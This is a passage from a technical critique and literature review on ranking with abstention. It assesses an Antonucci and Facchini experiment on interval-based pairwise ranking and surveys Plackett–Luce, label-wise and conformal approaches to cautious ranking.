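The experiment answers Antonucci and Facchini's first question, whether intervals can be narrow enough to be useful without any independence assumption. In every data set, with up to seven objects, the intervals were narrow enough to decide some pairs. The experiment also shows that the PSAT solver could handle these problems.

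It is much weaker evidence for abstaining. The truth was probably the majority preference in the same rankings that supplied the marginals. If so, the interval method can't be wrong on a decided pair, apart from rounding, because those rankings have the right marginals and the guarantee for decided queries applies to them. Smoothing doesn't change this. It is equivalent to adding two rankings spread evenly over all possibilities, so a share p becomes (Np + 1)/(N + 2), which is on the same side of .5 as p.

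The independence answer could still be wrong on a decided pair, but only if it fell on the other side of .5 from the whole interval, as in the last row of the table. This is probably rare, so we should expect high accuracy on decided pairs from almost any data, including random rankings. If the experiment used the plain product, answering "no" to both orders of a close pair would also have lowered the accuracy on undecided pairs for reasons unrelated to dependence.

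The four data sets also have only 52 pairs to score in total if each pair counts once, and Vehicle has only six. If two of those six were undecided, the accuracy on those two could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Alternatively, each complete ranking may have counted as a separate test, so that an answer for a pair was right in some rankings and wrong in others. A gap between decided and undecided pairs would then be just as unsurprising, because the best fixed answer is right at most 67% of the time for a pair with the interval [.44, .67] and at least 80% of the time for a pair with the interval [.80, .90].

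Abstaining helped only if accuracy on undecided pairs was below v, the value of an abstention, and the study doesn't specify v. It isn't enough for accuracy to be lower on undecided pairs than on decided ones. In the example with 18 rankings, all three pairs are undecided. Comparing the two products for each pair puts a ahead of b, a ahead of c, and c ahead of b, which is right in 61%, 56% and 50% of the rankings, or 56% on average. At v = .50, abstaining on all three would lower the average score from .56 to .50. If guesses are scored only against the majority order, the loss is larger, because guessing is right on both pairs that have a majority.

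The study also never lets the independence answer abstain, so it does not compare the two methods at equal coverage. A more informative test would compute the marginals from one part of the rankings, score both methods on the rest, and report coverage along with both accuracies. It should also use data with real dependences. *Inferring from an imprecise Plackett–Luce model* (Adam, Van Camp and colleagues, 2020) describes its ranking data sets, including Bodyfat, as mostly adapted from classification problems, so they may not resemble races or people's preferences.

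### Ranking with abstention when complete rankings are available

Most research on cautious ranking assumes that complete rankings, or at least pairwise comparisons, are available for training. In label ranking, for instance, the task is to predict how a particular customer would order a fixed set of products. In *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues estimate a probability for each pair and abstain if neither order has a probability above a threshold.

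The remaining answers may form a cycle. The new method avoids this by deriving the probabilities from a model that rules cycles out. In this model, called Plackett–Luce, each object has a strength v, and A is ahead of B with probability v_A / (v_A + v_B). On 5,000 customers' rankings of ten kinds of sushi, an older method that estimated each pair separately could answer at most about 40% of the pairs without producing cycles. The new method could answer any share of the pairs and was also more accurate.

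In credal choice logic, decided pairs can form a cycle when there are five objects, though the closed form above rules this out for three. Suppose the rankings DABCE, DEBCA and CABED each have a share of one third. No other distribution has these marginals, so every interval is a single number, and A is ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A with probability 2/3 each. All three decisions are right, but no ranking satisfies them all, so a user who needs a ranking must give up one of them. A Plackett–Luce model would not show the cycle.

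Adam and colleagues make the strengths imprecise. They keep every set of strengths that fits the training rankings nearly as well as the best one, and put A ahead of B if A's lowest strength is at least B's highest. They can abstain more or less often by changing what counts as "nearly", so methods can be compared at equal coverage. Credal choice logic has no such setting, because the marginals alone determine the width of its intervals. But a system could reach any coverage by ranking pairs by their guaranteed reward, as described earlier.

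Papers in this field report completeness, which is the same as coverage, and correctness, which is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, all divided by the number of pairs answered. Adding 1 to correctness and halving the result gives accuracy, so a correctness of .50 is an accuracy of 75%. Random guessing has a correctness of 0.

The closest work to the rank-count problem is *Cautious label ranking with label-wise decomposition* (Destercke, Masson and Poss, 2015), which estimates a set of distributions for each object's rank separately and then works out which pairs can be ordered. *Cautious label-wise ranking with constraint satisfactions* (Destercke and Carranza-Alarcon, 2018) questions whether the output should consist of ordered pairs. Suppose voters are split between ABC and CBA. No pair can be ordered, so a list of ordered pairs would be empty, but a list of possible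 places, with B second and A and C each first or third, describes the situation exactly. Rank counts provide such a list directly, so a system that abstains on every pair may still be able to report something useful.

*Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking* (2025) and *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (2026) use conformal prediction, which produces sets of possible answers that contain the true one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. This requires calibration examples with known ranks that are exchangeable with the new cases, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) fixes the coverage in advance and minimizes the average loss on the pairs answered. The best choice is to abstain on pairs whose expected loss is above a cutoff, which amounts to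 Chow's rule with the cutoff set by the required coverage.

None of these methods works with the counts alone, because they need other data to learn how objects go together. Antonucci and Facchini planned deeper experiments and more complex applications, but no follow-up on ranking seems to have appeared by the end of 2026.
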